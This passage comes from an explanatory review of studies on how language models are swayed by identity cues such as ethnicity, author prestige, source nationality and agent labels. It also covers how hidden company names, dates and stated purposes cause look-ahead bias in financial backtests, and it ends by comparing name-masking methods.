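The term ⟨v, u⟩ is the vector's position along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The edit moves every candidate to the midpoint and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. A second edit did the same for sex. Together, the two edits reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1.

The edit also shrank the college gap, although Karvonen and Marks had derived the direction from scenarios unrelated to these colleges. This is good evidence that the models were treating the college partly as a sign of race. It also suggests a way to deal with clues that nobody thought to delete, but it requires changing the model's internal calculations, which users of commercial models generally can't do. The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

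Hobbies and languages can also reveal a person's group. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote résumés without names for 100 jobs in Singapore, and varied only the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Gemini 3 Flash identified the intended ethnicity with an F1 score of 0.97 out of 1. Tan and colleagues then removed the clues one type at a time. The score stayed about the same until they removed the languages, when it fell to 0.13.

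The test removed the languages last, so it could not show how much the other clues would reveal if only the languages were deleted. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, gave every candidate on 620 Australian résumés the same language, English. Nine models still identified the intended background in 76% of cases. They always succeeded when the clues were explicit, and their success ranged from 9% to 69% when the clues were faint.

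A model that can infer someone's background doesn't necessarily use it, but Tan and colleagues found differences in outcomes. When 18 models compared each résumé with a version without the personal details, the win rates of the most and least favoured groups differed by about 7 percentage points. Résumés with details associated with Chinese men did best overall, and those with details associated with Malay and Indian candidates generally did worst. Some details may be relevant to a job, such as membership of a robotics club, which could indicate technical interest. But in a further test, four models still preferred Chinese candidates when the résumés differed only in the stated language, though none of the jobs required a particular language.

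Chen and Xiao, by contrast, found almost no effect on hiring scores, less than 0.13 points on a scale of 100. When they forbade ties, minority candidates seemed to be chosen only 0.39 times as often as Anglo candidates, but the models were mostly picking whichever résumé came first. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons. Forced choices and résumé order don't explain the Singapore result, because Tan and colleagues allowed ties and showed each pair in both orders. The two studies used different models, countries and clues, so both results may be correct for their own settings.

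### Authors and sources

The experiment with a prominent and a little-known author showed that human reviewers can judge a paper partly by its author. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models for the same tendency. The models reviewed 252 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, while the researchers changed one detail about the author at a time.

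All nine models favoured authors from highly ranked universities, though to very different degrees. For accepted papers, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave the higher rating to the highly ranked university in 25.2% of comparisons and to the lower-ranked one in 7.4%. The rest were ties. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 1.7% and 1.1%. The preference was explicit in some reviews: "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign." The effects of the author's apparent sex were smaller and varied in direction.

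Macharla Vasu and colleagues also report a hidden bias. A model's final rating is a whole number, but the model assigns a probability to every possible rating, and averaging over these gives a finer score:

soft rating = Σ r × P(r)

On this measure, Ministral 8B favoured the highly ranked university in 68.6% of comparisons for accepted papers, compared with 4.3% for whole-number ratings. The share rose because a difference of 0.01 counts as a win on the finer scale, which leaves few ties. The lower-ranked university's share also rose, from 1.5% to 26.6%, and the ratio between the two hardly changed. The finer scores therefore show a widespread preference, but not necessarily a large one.

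An author line may affect a model's review even when the author isn't prestigious. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini review ten published papers, either anonymously or under invented names at Harvard, Stanford or one of two much less prestigious public universities nearby. Showing an author lowered the share of recommendations to reject by 1.7 percentage points, from an average of roughly 7%. Listing a less prestigious university instead of Harvard or Stanford raised that share by only 0.5 points, so authors there probably still did better than anonymous ones. The less prestigious universities also lowered quality scores by about 1% when the model acted as editor and 0.6% when it acted as reviewer. These were good, peer-reviewed papers, and the effects could be larger for borderline submissions.

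Nationality produced some of the largest shifts in judgement. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 political and social topics. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement, once with no source and once under each of nine attributions, including "a person", "a person from China" and the name of a model. This produced 192,000 ratings.

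When no source was named, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of writer and judge. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered agreement for all four models. The drop was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, whose average fell by 6.2 percentage points overall and by 24.4 points on international politics. DeepSeek's agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". DeepSeek's explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle.

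Germani and Spitale argue that the models were checking whether a statement fitted the views they expected from its source. A second example supports this reading. Grok 2 rated a statement in favour of universal public healthcare 95% when it came from "a person" but 0% when it came from "a person from the USA", because the statement did not match the American system. General hostility to Chinese people would not explain that result. In both cases, the model judged whether the statement was typical of its source instead of whether it was right.

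Removing a label that describes a speaker may not remove all the bias if the wording reveals the same information. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) compared the effect of labelling someone a dialect speaker with the effect of showing models text written in dialect. Both led to biased associations. The two effects differed significantly in 44 of 60 tests, and the explicit label had the stronger effect in about 70% of those. Deleting the label would therefore often reduce the bias, but the dialect would preserve some of it.

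### Debate between models

In a multi-agent debate, several copies of a model, or several different models, answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. A majority vote then decides the final answer. The method is supposed to let good arguments correct mistakes, which won't happen if the agents adopt one another's answers or keep their own regardless of the arguments.

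The usual prompt labels one answer as the agent's own most recent opinion and the others as other agents' opinions. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, replaced these labels with "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2" and put the answers in random order, so no label showed an agent which answer was its own.

To measure the effect, they looked at cases where an agent and its peer had disagreed. Conformity is the share of these cases in which the agent switched to the peer's answer, and obstinacy is the share in which it kept its own. A simple model of belief explains why the difference between them matters. Suppose an agent starts with a certain amount of belief α in each possible answer. When it reads the two opinions, it adds a weight w to each, and it then chooses each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total. This gives:

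conformity − obstinacy = [(α_peer − α_own) + (w_peer − w_own)] / total

The first bracket is a difference in belief about the answers, and the second is extra weight an answer receives only because of its label. Without labels, the agent has no reason to weigh the two opinions differently, so the second bracket should be zero. The first bracket should average out over many questions if all the agents are copies of one model. Choi and colleagues subtract the gap without labels from the gap with labels and call the result the Identity Bias Coefficient. A positive value means the labels made agents defer to their peers.

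The table gives the results for medical exam questions after one round of debate.

| Model | With labels: switched / kept own | Without labels: switched / kept own |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | 80.0% / 19.2% | 51.2% / 48.8% |
| Qwen-7B | 70.9% / 27.4% | 49.8% / 47.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.8% / 38.2% | 50.9% / 47.3% |
| Llama-8B | 54.3% / 39.2% | 39.2% / 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.4% / 48.6% | 40.8% / 47.5% |

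Qwen-32B abandoned its own answer four times out of five when it knew which answer was its own, and about half the time when it didn't. The coefficient was positive in 18 of the 20 combinations of five models and four question sets. Both exceptions were for Mistral-7B, which kept its own answers more often when they were labelled. Hiding the labels did not always bring the gap close to zero. Llama-8B went from favouring its peer's answer to favouring its own by a similar margin, which the theory doesn't predict.

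Removing the labels also made Qwen-32B switch from a correct answer to a peer's wrong one 64.3% less often on the medical questions, and from a wrong answer to a peer's correct one only 14.9% less often. But the overall accuracy of the debates stayed about the same. Choi and colleagues had expected this, because hiding the labels gives the agents no new evidence about the question.

### When the source is evidence

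Sometimes a source deserves extra weight. Suppose two agents disagree on a yes-or-no question, and from past results one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. If their errors are independent, the probability that the first is right this time is

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.86

An agent that sees two equally convincing arguments, but not who made them, can do no better than 50%. Here the label identifying the speaker contains most of the useful information, so hiding it would make the debate worse.

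Choi and colleagues accept that identity can be useful in this way, and they tested whether hiding it stops agents from listening to an expert. They told some copies of Qwen-7B to act as a doctor and others to act as a general assistant. Hiding the labels made agents a third less likely to adopt either one's answer. But the "doctor" and the assistant both scored about 80% on the medical questions when working alone, so the test can't show what happens when one agent actually knows more.

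The same issue arises in peer review. Howell and colleagues argue that prestige carried no information about the work in their experiment, because the manuscripts were identical. That is convincing for anything a reviewer can check on the page, such as a mathematical proof, but less so for a laboratory result, where the reviewer has to trust that the authors did what they describe. An author's record of reliable work could be relevant to that trust even if the text is the same, though affiliation with a famous university is a much weaker guide.

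When a source's reliability is known, a prompt can include evidence of it without naming the source. For example, it can describe an agent as having been right on 90% of similar questions without revealing which model it is, or describe a reviewer's source as a laboratory whose earlier results others have reproduced.

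## Why do names matter when a model is tested on past events?

Backtesting means applying a forecasting method to past events to see how well it would have done. For example, an investor can apply a rule for trading on news to headlines from 2015 to the present and calculate what each trade would have earned. The result is informative only if the method uses nothing that was unknown on the day of each trade. With ordinary statistical models, researchers ensure this by fitting the model to data up to a certain date, testing it on the following period, then moving the date forward and repeating.

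Retraining a large language model for every test date is impractical, so researchers test one finished model on the whole period, most of which usually lies before its knowledge cutoff. GPT-3.5's training data ran to September 2021, so when researchers test it on a headline from January 2015, it has already been trained on more than six years of later text. A good result may then show that the model can interpret news, or only that it memorized what happened next.

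The two effects that Glasserman and Lin distinguish should influence a backtest differently. Look-ahead bias, which comes from knowing what happened immediately after a headline, should flatter the results, since a model that remembers a jump in the share price will recommend buying just before it. Distraction, which covers every other way in which the name changes the answer, can help if general knowledge of a company makes a headline easier to interpret, or do harm if a good reputation makes bad news look harmless. Writing R for a strategy's average return:

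R(original) − R(replaced) = L + D

Before the model's training cutoff, look-ahead bias should either raise a strategy's returns or leave them unchanged. After the cutoff, it has no effect. So if a strategy earns more without names before the cutoff, distraction must lower returns by more than look-ahead bias raises them. This reasoning assumes that replacing a name removes only the model's knowledge of the company. If the replacement also removes facts that the model needs to understand the headline, the effect of losing them is counted as part of the distraction effect.

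### GPT-3.5 with and without company names

Glasserman and Lin used two sets of headlines from January 2015 to December 2022. They collected 129,431 headlines from the web, covering 6,723 companies of all sizes. Another 181,908 came from the news agency Thomson Reuters and covered 678 companies in the S&P 500. The median market value was $2.6 billion in the web set and $57 billion in the Thomson Reuters set.

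GPT-3.5 classified each headline as good, bad or uncertain news for the company's share price in the short term. Glasserman and Lin scored these answers as 1, −1 and 0, and averaged the scores when a company had several headlines at once. Their strategy bought shares with a positive score and sold short those with a negative one, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. It put the same amount into each company and closed every position by the end of the next trading day. They wanted to compare the original headlines with a version in which a program had replaced the names of the companies and their well-known products. They ignored trading costs because they weren't trying to design a strategy that anyone could use.

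The table gives the average daily return in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the names made no difference.

| Headlines | Period | Original | Names replaced | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Before the cutoff | 25.08 | 30.97 | 0.066 |
| Thomson Reuters | Before the cutoff | 10.74 | 13.84 | 0.017 |
| Web | After the cutoff | 16.32 | 11.09 | 0.23 |
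| Thomson Reuters | After the cutoff | 6.07 | 12.23 | 0.064 |

Before the cutoff, the strategy earned more without names on both sets of headlines, by 5.89 basis points a day for the web headlines and 3.10 for the Thomson Reuters headlines. (The paper's text gives the Thomson Reuters gap as 4.37, but that is the difference between the standard deviations.) Only the Thomson Reuters gap is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. The result surprised Glasserman and Lin, since look-ahead bias should have favoured the original headlines. They concluded that distraction reduced returns by more than look-ahead bias raised them.

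The higher returns also came with larger swings. Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns, scaled up to a year. Based on the daily figures, replacing names raised this ratio from about 2.2 to 2.7 for the Thomson Reuters headlines, but only from 2.17 to 2.24 for the web headlines, where risk rose almost in proportion to return.

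A second measure also shows a clearer effect for the large companies. Glasserman and Lin estimated how much a share's next return rose with each extra point of score. For the Thomson Reuters headlines before the cutoff, the increase was 15.7 basis points with names and 20.9 without, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. After the cutoff, it was 13.4 with names and 22.4 without, with a p-value of 0.07 for the difference. The web headlines showed no significant difference in either period.

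The figures from after the cutoff are hard to interpret. If distraction were equally strong in both periods, subtracting the later gap from the earlier one would leave only look-ahead bias. For the Thomson Reuters headlines, this gives about 3 basis points a day in favour of the original headlines, which is plausible. For the web headlines, it gives 11 basis points in the opposite direction, which look-ahead bias cannot explain. Either distraction changed between the periods or the later figures are largely noise, since they cover only 314 trading days, compared with about 1,700 before the cutoff. Glasserman and Lin suggest that most of the earlier distraction came from knowledge of the future. That would fit the web headlines, where the gap reversed after the cutoff, but not the Thomson Reuters headlines, where it doubled.

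Knowledge of the future can also be a distraction, because a model may know what happened long after a trade. When a headline reported that Pfizer would buy Allergan for $160 billion, GPT-3.5 judged the news bad for Allergan with the name visible and good with the name replaced. Allergan's shares rose 6% in the next trading period. Six months later the deal collapsed and they fell 15%. If GPT-3.5 had learned of the collapse, that knowledge was correct but misleading for a one-day trade. Its explanation mentioned only debt and the difficulty of combining the companies, so it is unclear whether knowledge of the collapse affected its answer.

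### Overconfidence and company size

Glasserman and Lin partly attribute the result to overconfidence. They looked at headlines on which GPT-3.5 took a position with the name visible but stayed neutral with it replaced, or the reverse. In the Thomson Reuters set before the cutoff, wrong positions on these headlines lost an average of 138 basis points when the name was visible and 91 when it was replaced. The corresponding losses in the web set were 242 and 97. Seeing the name thus seemed to lead GPT-3.5 into some very bad trades that it would otherwise have avoided.

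But seeing the name also led GPT-3.5 to make good trades. With names visible in the Thomson Reuters headlines, it took a position on about 14% of the headlines it judged neutral without them. It was right on slightly more than half of these and earned 141 basis points when it was right, so the gains roughly cancelled the losses. Over all trades, the average return works out at about 12 basis points with names and 11 without. The large losses therefore don't explain why the daily portfolio did better without names. Glasserman and Lin caution that the two calculations are not directly comparable, because the portfolio first averages each day's trades.

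The web figures also appear to contain an error. On headlines where the model answered correctly with the original names and wrongly with the names replaced, the two strategies held opposite positions in the same shares, so one should have lost what the other gained. Instead, the table lists a gain of 278 basis points with names and a loss of 4 without them. Some of the answers classed as wrong probably led to no trade, which would make the average loss without names look too small.

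Company size gives some independent support for distraction. GPT-3.5 should have learned more about large companies, and it was more willing to take a position on them. In the web set before the cutoff, the companies it recommended buying were worth $35 billion on average and those it recommended selling $42 billion, compared with $18 billion for the rest. The pattern continued after the cutoff, when look-ahead bias could not have caused it. But the reason may be that headlines about large companies contain more definite news. Comparing results for the same companies with their names replaced would help separate these explanations, but Glasserman and Lin do not report such a comparison.

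The finding that distraction outweighed look-ahead bias in GPT-3.5 may not hold for other models. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and a newer model may have memorized more about individual days or be less influenced by irrelevant information from its training. Distinguishing the two effects is still useful because it explains why a backtest can be contaminated without being too optimistic.

### Dates and stated purposes

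A name is only one of the cues that can lead a model to use later knowledge. In economic forecasting, a date can be enough. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave three models the latest US interest rate, inflation and growth figures and asked for forecasts a year ahead. The prompt limited the models to these figures and knowledge from more than three years before the forecast date. One version of the prompt gave the true date, such as May 15, 2005, and the other gave the same figures with a false date, February 15, 2030. A model that followed the instruction should have made the same forecasts in both cases.

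Eliseev and Seleznev did this for 80 dates from 2005 to 2025 and collected 100 forecasts per version. All three models, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, failed the test for all three economic variables. The forecasts differed most around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic of 2020. For example, the figures for November 2008 showed growth of 0.8% and inflation of 3.7%. When the prompt gave the true date, the models mostly interpreted these figures as the start of a recession. When it gave a date in 2030, they put more emphasis on the risk of inflation and forecast higher values for every variable. DeepSeek's explanations often cited only the supplied figures, so it would have been hard to suspect that the date had mattered without the second version.

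A model could fail this test without look-ahead bias if it used information about 2007, which the instruction forbids but any forecaster had in 2008. Eliseev and Seleznev therefore ran a second test that allowed information up to the forecast date. The forecasts still differed, and a few explanations showed why by citing events after that date. Given figures from August 2008, Qwen3 based an inflation forecast partly on the fall in oil prices "in late 2008 and early 2009".

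A backtest can mislead even when the model uses only information that was available on the forecast date. A model forecasting from the figures for May 2021 can draw on training data about the economy's recovery from the pandemic. When the same model is later used for a real forecast, it will have no information about the events behind the newest figures unless the prompt supplies it. Eliseev and Seleznev call this context bias. They also tested whether changing the date shifts forecasts when the model has no outcomes to remember, by comparing future dates up to 2035. It sometimes did, but usually by much less than replacing a true date with a false one.

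The stated purpose of a task can also act as a cue. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) had GPT-4o-mini read transcripts of earnings calls, in which a company's managers discuss its results with investors, and rate each company's business sentiment from −1 to 1. One version of the prompt included an extra sentence saying that the score would help predict monthly stock returns. The transcript, ticker and date stayed the same, so the extra sentence was no reason to change the rating.

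Each month, Cao and colleagues compared the returns of the highest-scoring fifth of companies with those of the lowest-scoring fifth. Before the model's cutoff in October 2023, the gap was 1.07 percentage points a month without the extra sentence stating the purpose and 1.55 with it. After the cutoff, the gap was 2.24 points without the sentence and 2.27 with it. Stating the purpose therefore improved the scores only for months whose outcomes the model might have known. The pattern was the same with Gemini 2.5.

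Cao and colleagues found an effect of about the same size even when the prompt did not openly state the purpose. They put an exchange before the task in which a user asked whether sentiment scores predict stock returns. So a researcher who discusses a project with a chatbot and then asks it to rate documents in the same conversation could bias the ratings by accident.

First Republic Bank held an earnings call on April 24, 2023, a week before it failed. When GPT-5 did not know the purpose of the rating, it rated the bank's sentiment for that month at 0.3, and its reasoning covered only the call. When it knew the purpose, it gave a rating of −0.55 and referred to "their failure on May 1, 2023". This is a single case, but it is direct evidence that the model used a later event.

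Glasserman and Lin revealed the purpose in every prompt by asking directly about the share price. Replacing names should weaken the effect of a stated purpose, since the model has to identify the company in a transcript before it can recall what happened to that company. Cao and colleagues did not test this.

### Telling the model to ignore the future, or testing it only on new events

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model not to use later knowledge. Eliseev and Seleznev's prompts began with such an instruction, marked "IMPORTANT" with three exclamation marks, but it did not work reliably. Cao and colleagues tried a more elaborate instruction, which told the model to choose a score, look for signs that the score relied on hindsight or on the company's reputation, and then correct it. This removed about 45% of the extra predictive power that came from stating the purpose, though the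 estimates are imprecise. A prompt cannot delete information that training has distributed across a model's parameters. Cao and colleagues also cite work by Alejandro Lopez-Lira, Yuehua Tang and Mingyin Zhu, who found that models recalled economic data even when the prompt forbade it.

Testing only on events after a model's training cutoff removes look-ahead bias, if the model cannot search the web. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a measure of how much Llama-3.3-70B had memorised about a company on a given date. The measure fell sharply after the model's cutoff in December 2023, and memorisation had no detectable effect on the model's forecasts for 2024. But published cutoffs can be vague, and Eliseev and Seleznev prefer to count from a model's release date.

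The main cost is time. A common test of whether a strategy's profits are more than luck uses the statistic

t ≈ S × √T

where S is the annual Sharpe ratio and T the number of years. A value of about 2 counts as significant. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1, which is good by ordinary standards, needs four years of data to reach it. By then the model will be obsolete, and the wait begins again with its successor.

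### Models trained only on earlier text

A more thorough solution is to train a separate model for each period, using only text that existed at the time. He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built two such series, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, with a model for every year from 1999 to 2024. To check for leaks of later text, they asked each ChronoBERT model who became president after various elections. No model named anyone who first took office after its training text ended.

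They then used the models to turn financial news into lists of numbers, from which a separate statistical model predicted the next day's returns. ChronoBERT achieved a Sharpe ratio of 4.80, using only versions trained before the year being tested. Llama 3.1, which is more than 50 times larger and was trained on text written after most of the news, achieved 4.90. The difference was not statistically significant. He and colleagues concluded that look-ahead bias was modest in this task, but stressed that this depends on the model and the application. Because the language model did not judge companies itself, it had less opportunity to use information from its training about what happened next than a model that answers a question directly.

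*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), a later paper by the same team, tested direct answers by having a chat version of ChronoGPT classify headlines as favourable, unfavourable or unclear. The resulting Sharpe ratio was 0.95, compared with 1.53 for Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat and 1.76 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Even if look-ahead bias explained the whole difference, 54% to 62% of the two larger models' Sharpe ratios would remain without it. The true share is probably higher, because those models were also better at understanding language. Knowledge of the future was clearly not enough to produce a high Sharpe ratio, since the smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had a ratio of only 0.38.

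*DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduced this difference in ability by comparing models of the same size and design. The team trained twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024 and tested them on about 61,000 headlines. The Sharpe ratio was 3.20 when the model with the previous year's cutoff judged each headline, and 3.65 when the 2024 model judged them all.

To test whether the extra knowledge predicted returns, Yan and colleagues split the 2024 model's signal in two:

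r = firm effect + date effect + β₁ s_f + β₂ (s_b − s_f) + ε

Here r is the next day's return, s_f is the score from the model with no later knowledge, and s_b is the score from the 2024 model. β₂ measures whether the 2024 model's changes to the earlier scores helped to predict returns. They did, as an increase of one standard deviation in that difference went with a return 26.4 basis points higher. This figure covers only the part of the signal on which the models disagreed, while for the whole signal, the return associated with one standard deviation rose from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points. Some of that gain could come from slightly better language skills, as the 2024 model also did best in general tests.

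Both teams found that models keep much of their ability to predict returns from news without knowledge of later events, but Yan and colleagues also found a clear look-ahead effect. Their test is better at detecting this effect in direct answers, because He and colleagues compared models that differed greatly in size and training.

These models take a lot of computing to build and are weak by current standards. Each round of pretraining for DatedGPT took about 2,000 hours on A100 processors, and a researcher who needs a different cutoff has to train another model. DatedGPT has 1.3 billion parameters, and even the larger models in a similar series have only 4 billion. The chat version of ChronoGPT won 12.6% to 16.8% of head-to-head comparisons with Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, which was trained on about 31 times as much text. Researchers can use such models to study how much can be predicted without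 hindsight, but not to find out how well a leading commercial model would have traded in 2015.

### Subtracting the model's memories

It is also possible to leave a model as it is and interfere with the way it chooses its words. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, do this with a method called FinCAD. A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and at each step it gives every possible token a score, known as a logit. FinCAD runs the model twice. The first prompt contains the financial data. The second contains only the stock, the date and the task, with an instruction designed to make the model recall what happened. FinCAD then combines the two sets of logits:

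combined logits = (1 + α) × logits with data − α × logits from memory

Suppose that, with the data, the model gives "buy" a logit of 2 and "sell" a logit of 1, so it chooses "buy" about 73% of the time. From memory alone, the logits are 3 and 0. If α is 0.5, both combined logits are 1.5, and the model is equally likely to choose either. The subtraction removes the preference for buying that came from memory.

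Choosing α is difficult because subtracting too much would also damage sound reasoning. Li and colleagues first ask the model to complete a sentence about whether a stock went up or down after a given date, then compare its confidence with its average for the same stock on twelve other dates. They raise α when the confidence is unusual for that date, which suggests that the model memorized the outcome. If confidence is steady across all dates, α stays low because this suggests that the prediction reflects the company in general.

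FinCAD sharply cut Qwen2.5-14B's simulated profits for 2010 to 2020. An initial $100,000 invested in Nvidia shares grew to $237,000 with FinCAD, compared with $1,089,000 without it. In 2025, after the model's cutoff, FinCAD left the Nvidia result unchanged. One would expect this pattern if FinCAD removed memories, but nobody knows how much of the original profit came from memory, so the correction may be too large or too small.

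Li and colleagues also compared remedies by how well a backtest ranks models in the order of their later performance. Eleven models traded an S&P 500 index fund, first over 2010 to 2020 and then over 2025. The correlation between the two rankings, averaged over many subsets of the models, was 0.779 with no remedy and 0.846 with FinCAD. It fell to 0.547 with names and tickers replaced, and to 0.482 with a stronger instruction to ignore the future.

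This result is weak evidence against replacing names because the comparison was uneven. All the models traded without names in the placeholder test but saw the real names in 2025. If some models depend on names more than others, their ranking would change between the two periods even if the placeholders had removed all look-ahead bias. The comparison also rests on a single fund, one year of later results and one run per condition.

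FinCAD needs access to a model's logits, which many commercial services don't provide in full, and a second calculation for every token. Li and colleagues tested it only on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. At a fixed strength, it changed average scores on general tests by between −4.3 and +2.2 percentage points, and one model lost 21.3 points on a set of school mathematics problems. They acknowledge that it removes only part of the look-ahead bias.

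### Why researchers still replace names

Researchers can replace names without training a new model or having access to an existing model's internal calculations. The method works with the most capable commercial systems and lets researchers use decades of past data. They can also measure how much the replacement changes the results by running the model on both the original and altered texts.

Masking can destroy information in the text, as He and colleagues warn, and it may raise the cost of running the model, according to *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025). The model may also still recognise a company whose name has been replaced with a placeholder. The experiments with dates and stated purposes suggest that a careful backtest should hide those too, where the task allows it.

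Replacing names also reduces distraction by the model's general opinion of a company. Testing after the cutoff, using a model trained on earlier text and using FinCAD all leave that opinion in place, in FinCAD's case by design. If the name is removed and nothing else identifies the company, the model cannot apply its opinion of that company. Glasserman and Lin therefore suggest replacing names even in live trading, where look-ahead bias cannot occur.

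## How are names replaced, step by step?

To hide a company, someone has to find every word in the text that identifies it and choose what to put there instead. The simplest programs look for one known name. Others tag every name and number, rewrite the text until a second model can't tell which company it describes, or exchange names between documents. A short passage about an invented company illustrates the differences:

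> Brackmoor Medical reported today that first-quarter revenue rose 6% to $412 million. Chief executive Lena Ortiz said that Merrow Hospitals had ordered 9,000 Cordalis heart monitors since the recall in March. BMD will close its plant in Dayton and lay off 300 people.

The company's official name is Brackmoor Medical Devices, Inc. Cordalis is its best-known product, and Merrow Hospitals is a customer.

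### Searching for a known name

Glasserman and Lin knew which company each headline was about, so their program only had to find that company's name. It took the official name and removed punctuation and endings such as "Inc" or "Limited", which headlines rarely include. For the invented company, this leaves "Brackmoor Medical Devices".

Journalists often shorten names, so a search for the exact wording would miss many mentions. The program therefore compared the official name with every stretch of text of the same length, then with shorter stretches, and gave each pair a similarity score. The score uses the InDel distance, which is the number of insertions and deletions needed to turn one string of characters into another. The usual way to put it on a scale from 0 to 100 is

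similarity = 100 × (1 − InDel distance / combined length)

"Brackmoor Medical" has 17 characters and the full name has 25, for a combined length of 42. Deleting 8 characters from the full name gives the shorter one, so the score is (42 − 8) / 42, or about 81 out of 100. Glasserman and Lin accepted anything above 80 as a match.

"Brackmoor" alone would score only 53 on this formula. To catch such short forms, the program isolated the words that the two strings shared before computing the score. It could then recognise "Costco" as Costco Wholesale Corporation. Such loose matching can also cause mistakes when a company's name contains an ordinary word. For example, the program might treat "medical" on its own as a mention of Brackmoor.

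Abbreviations needed a separate search, which would find "BMD" in the passage. For products, the program queried the Google Knowledge Graph, a public database of facts about people, places and things, and took up to 20 products and services per company. It replaced every match with "Blahblahblah". (Other random strings gave similar results.) If the database listed Cordalis, the passage would become:

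> Blahblahblah reported today that first-quarter revenue rose 6% to $412 million. Chief executive Lena Ortiz said that Merrow Hospitals had ordered 9,000 Blahblahblah heart monitors since the recall in March. Blahblahblah will close its plant in Dayton and lay off 300 people.

The chief executive, the customer and the factory town are still there, and any of them could identify the company. Real headlines had the same problem. One reported that the game "Halo Infinite" would not be ready in time for the new Xbox and that Microsoft's stock had slipped. The program replaced both "Xbox" and "Microsoft" with "Blahblahblah" but left "Halo Infinite", which is a Microsoft game. The new headline read in part "will not debut with new Blahblahblah; Blahblahblah stock slips", which was also harder to follow because the same word now stood for both the company and its console.

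The program also left other companies visible, because it hid only the one the question was about. One headline reported that AMD's shares had fallen and Xilinx's had soared on news of merger talks. Whether the question was about AMD or Xilinx, the other name stayed visible, and a model that had memorized the merger could use it to work out the hidden one.

The program changed 78% of the web headlines and 99% of the Thomson Reuters headlines. Glasserman and Lin used the rest unchanged, reasoning that they did not mention the company directly. One, for example, was about the market for American oil acreage. But the program also left a headline unchanged when it missed the company's name, so some of these headlines may still have contained identifying names.

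### Tagging every name

Named-entity recognition uses a model trained to find names and other specific items in a text and sort them into types, so it doesn't need a list of names in advance. Glasserman and Lin tried this with spaCy, a software library, but rejected it because it often missed companies and removed important content.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, used spaCy's most capable English model on transcripts of earnings calls. It recognises 18 types of entity. Their program numbers the entities of each type in order of appearance, stores each name with its label in a table, and applies the table to the whole text. In a call by Apple, "Apple" becomes ORG_1 throughout and "Tim Cook" becomes PERSON_1. The Brackmoor passage would look something like this:

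> ORG_1 reported DATE_1 that DATE_2 revenue rose PERCENT_1 to MONEY_1. Chief executive PERSON_1 said that ORG_2 had ordered CARDINAL_1 PRODUCT_1 heart monitors since the recall in DATE_3. ORG_3 will close its plant in GPE_1 and lay off CARDINAL_2 people.

spaCy uses the label CARDINAL for plain numbers and GPE for countries, cities and states. This version hides much more than searching for a known name does, but the reader can still tell a person from a product.

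However, a table that matches exact wording gives BMD its own label, because it doesn't record that BMD and Brackmoor Medical are the same company. A model might then conclude that a different company is closing its plant. A list of alternative names would prevent this. Software that works out which expressions refer to the same thing would also help, but it makes mistakes, as Chen and colleagues found when they checked the CNN questions.

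Tagging also hides words that identify nobody. In the Apple call, spaCy's model replaced "today" with DATE_1 and "annual" with DATE_2, so the company's annual report became its "DATE_2 report". It also replaced "SEC", the US securities regulator, with ORG_2, although nearly every US-listed company files reports with the SEC.

The same model can also misclassify words or miss names. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (Greve and Sablica, 2025) used the model on earnings calls by technology companies. In one passage, the model listed "Automotive", the name of a market, as an organisation and missed "CCIX", the abbreviation of a technical standard.

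Missing a name is a more serious error than mislabelling it. If the software takes Cordalis for a company, it gives the product the wrong label, but if it takes Cordalis for an ordinary word, the name stays in the text. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) argues that once a program has failed to recognise a person's name, no later step can protect it, and that the risk is greatest for names that could also refer to a place, an object or an organisation.

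A large language model can instead find the text to hide, and it may be better at recognising that BMD and Brackmoor are the same company. In *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026), a study of reports by stock analysts, a language model proposes the pieces of text to hide. The procedure checks each piece against the original report to avoid replacing words that the report does not contain. It then replaces the piece with a label for its category and leaves the rest of the wording unchanged.

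### Rewriting the text until a second model fails

Even without any names, a recall of heart monitors followed by the closure of a plant might be enough for a model to guess the company. In 2025 Engelberg, Manela, Mullins and Vulicevic proposed a method called entity neutering, which tests for this and rewrites the text if necessary. Wu and colleagues used it in the following form:

1. A language model replaces identifying terms with labels.
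2. An independent model reads the result and guesses the company and the date. If both guesses are wrong, the text is finished.
3. If either guess is right, a model paraphrases the text, changing the sentence structure and any recognisable expressions.
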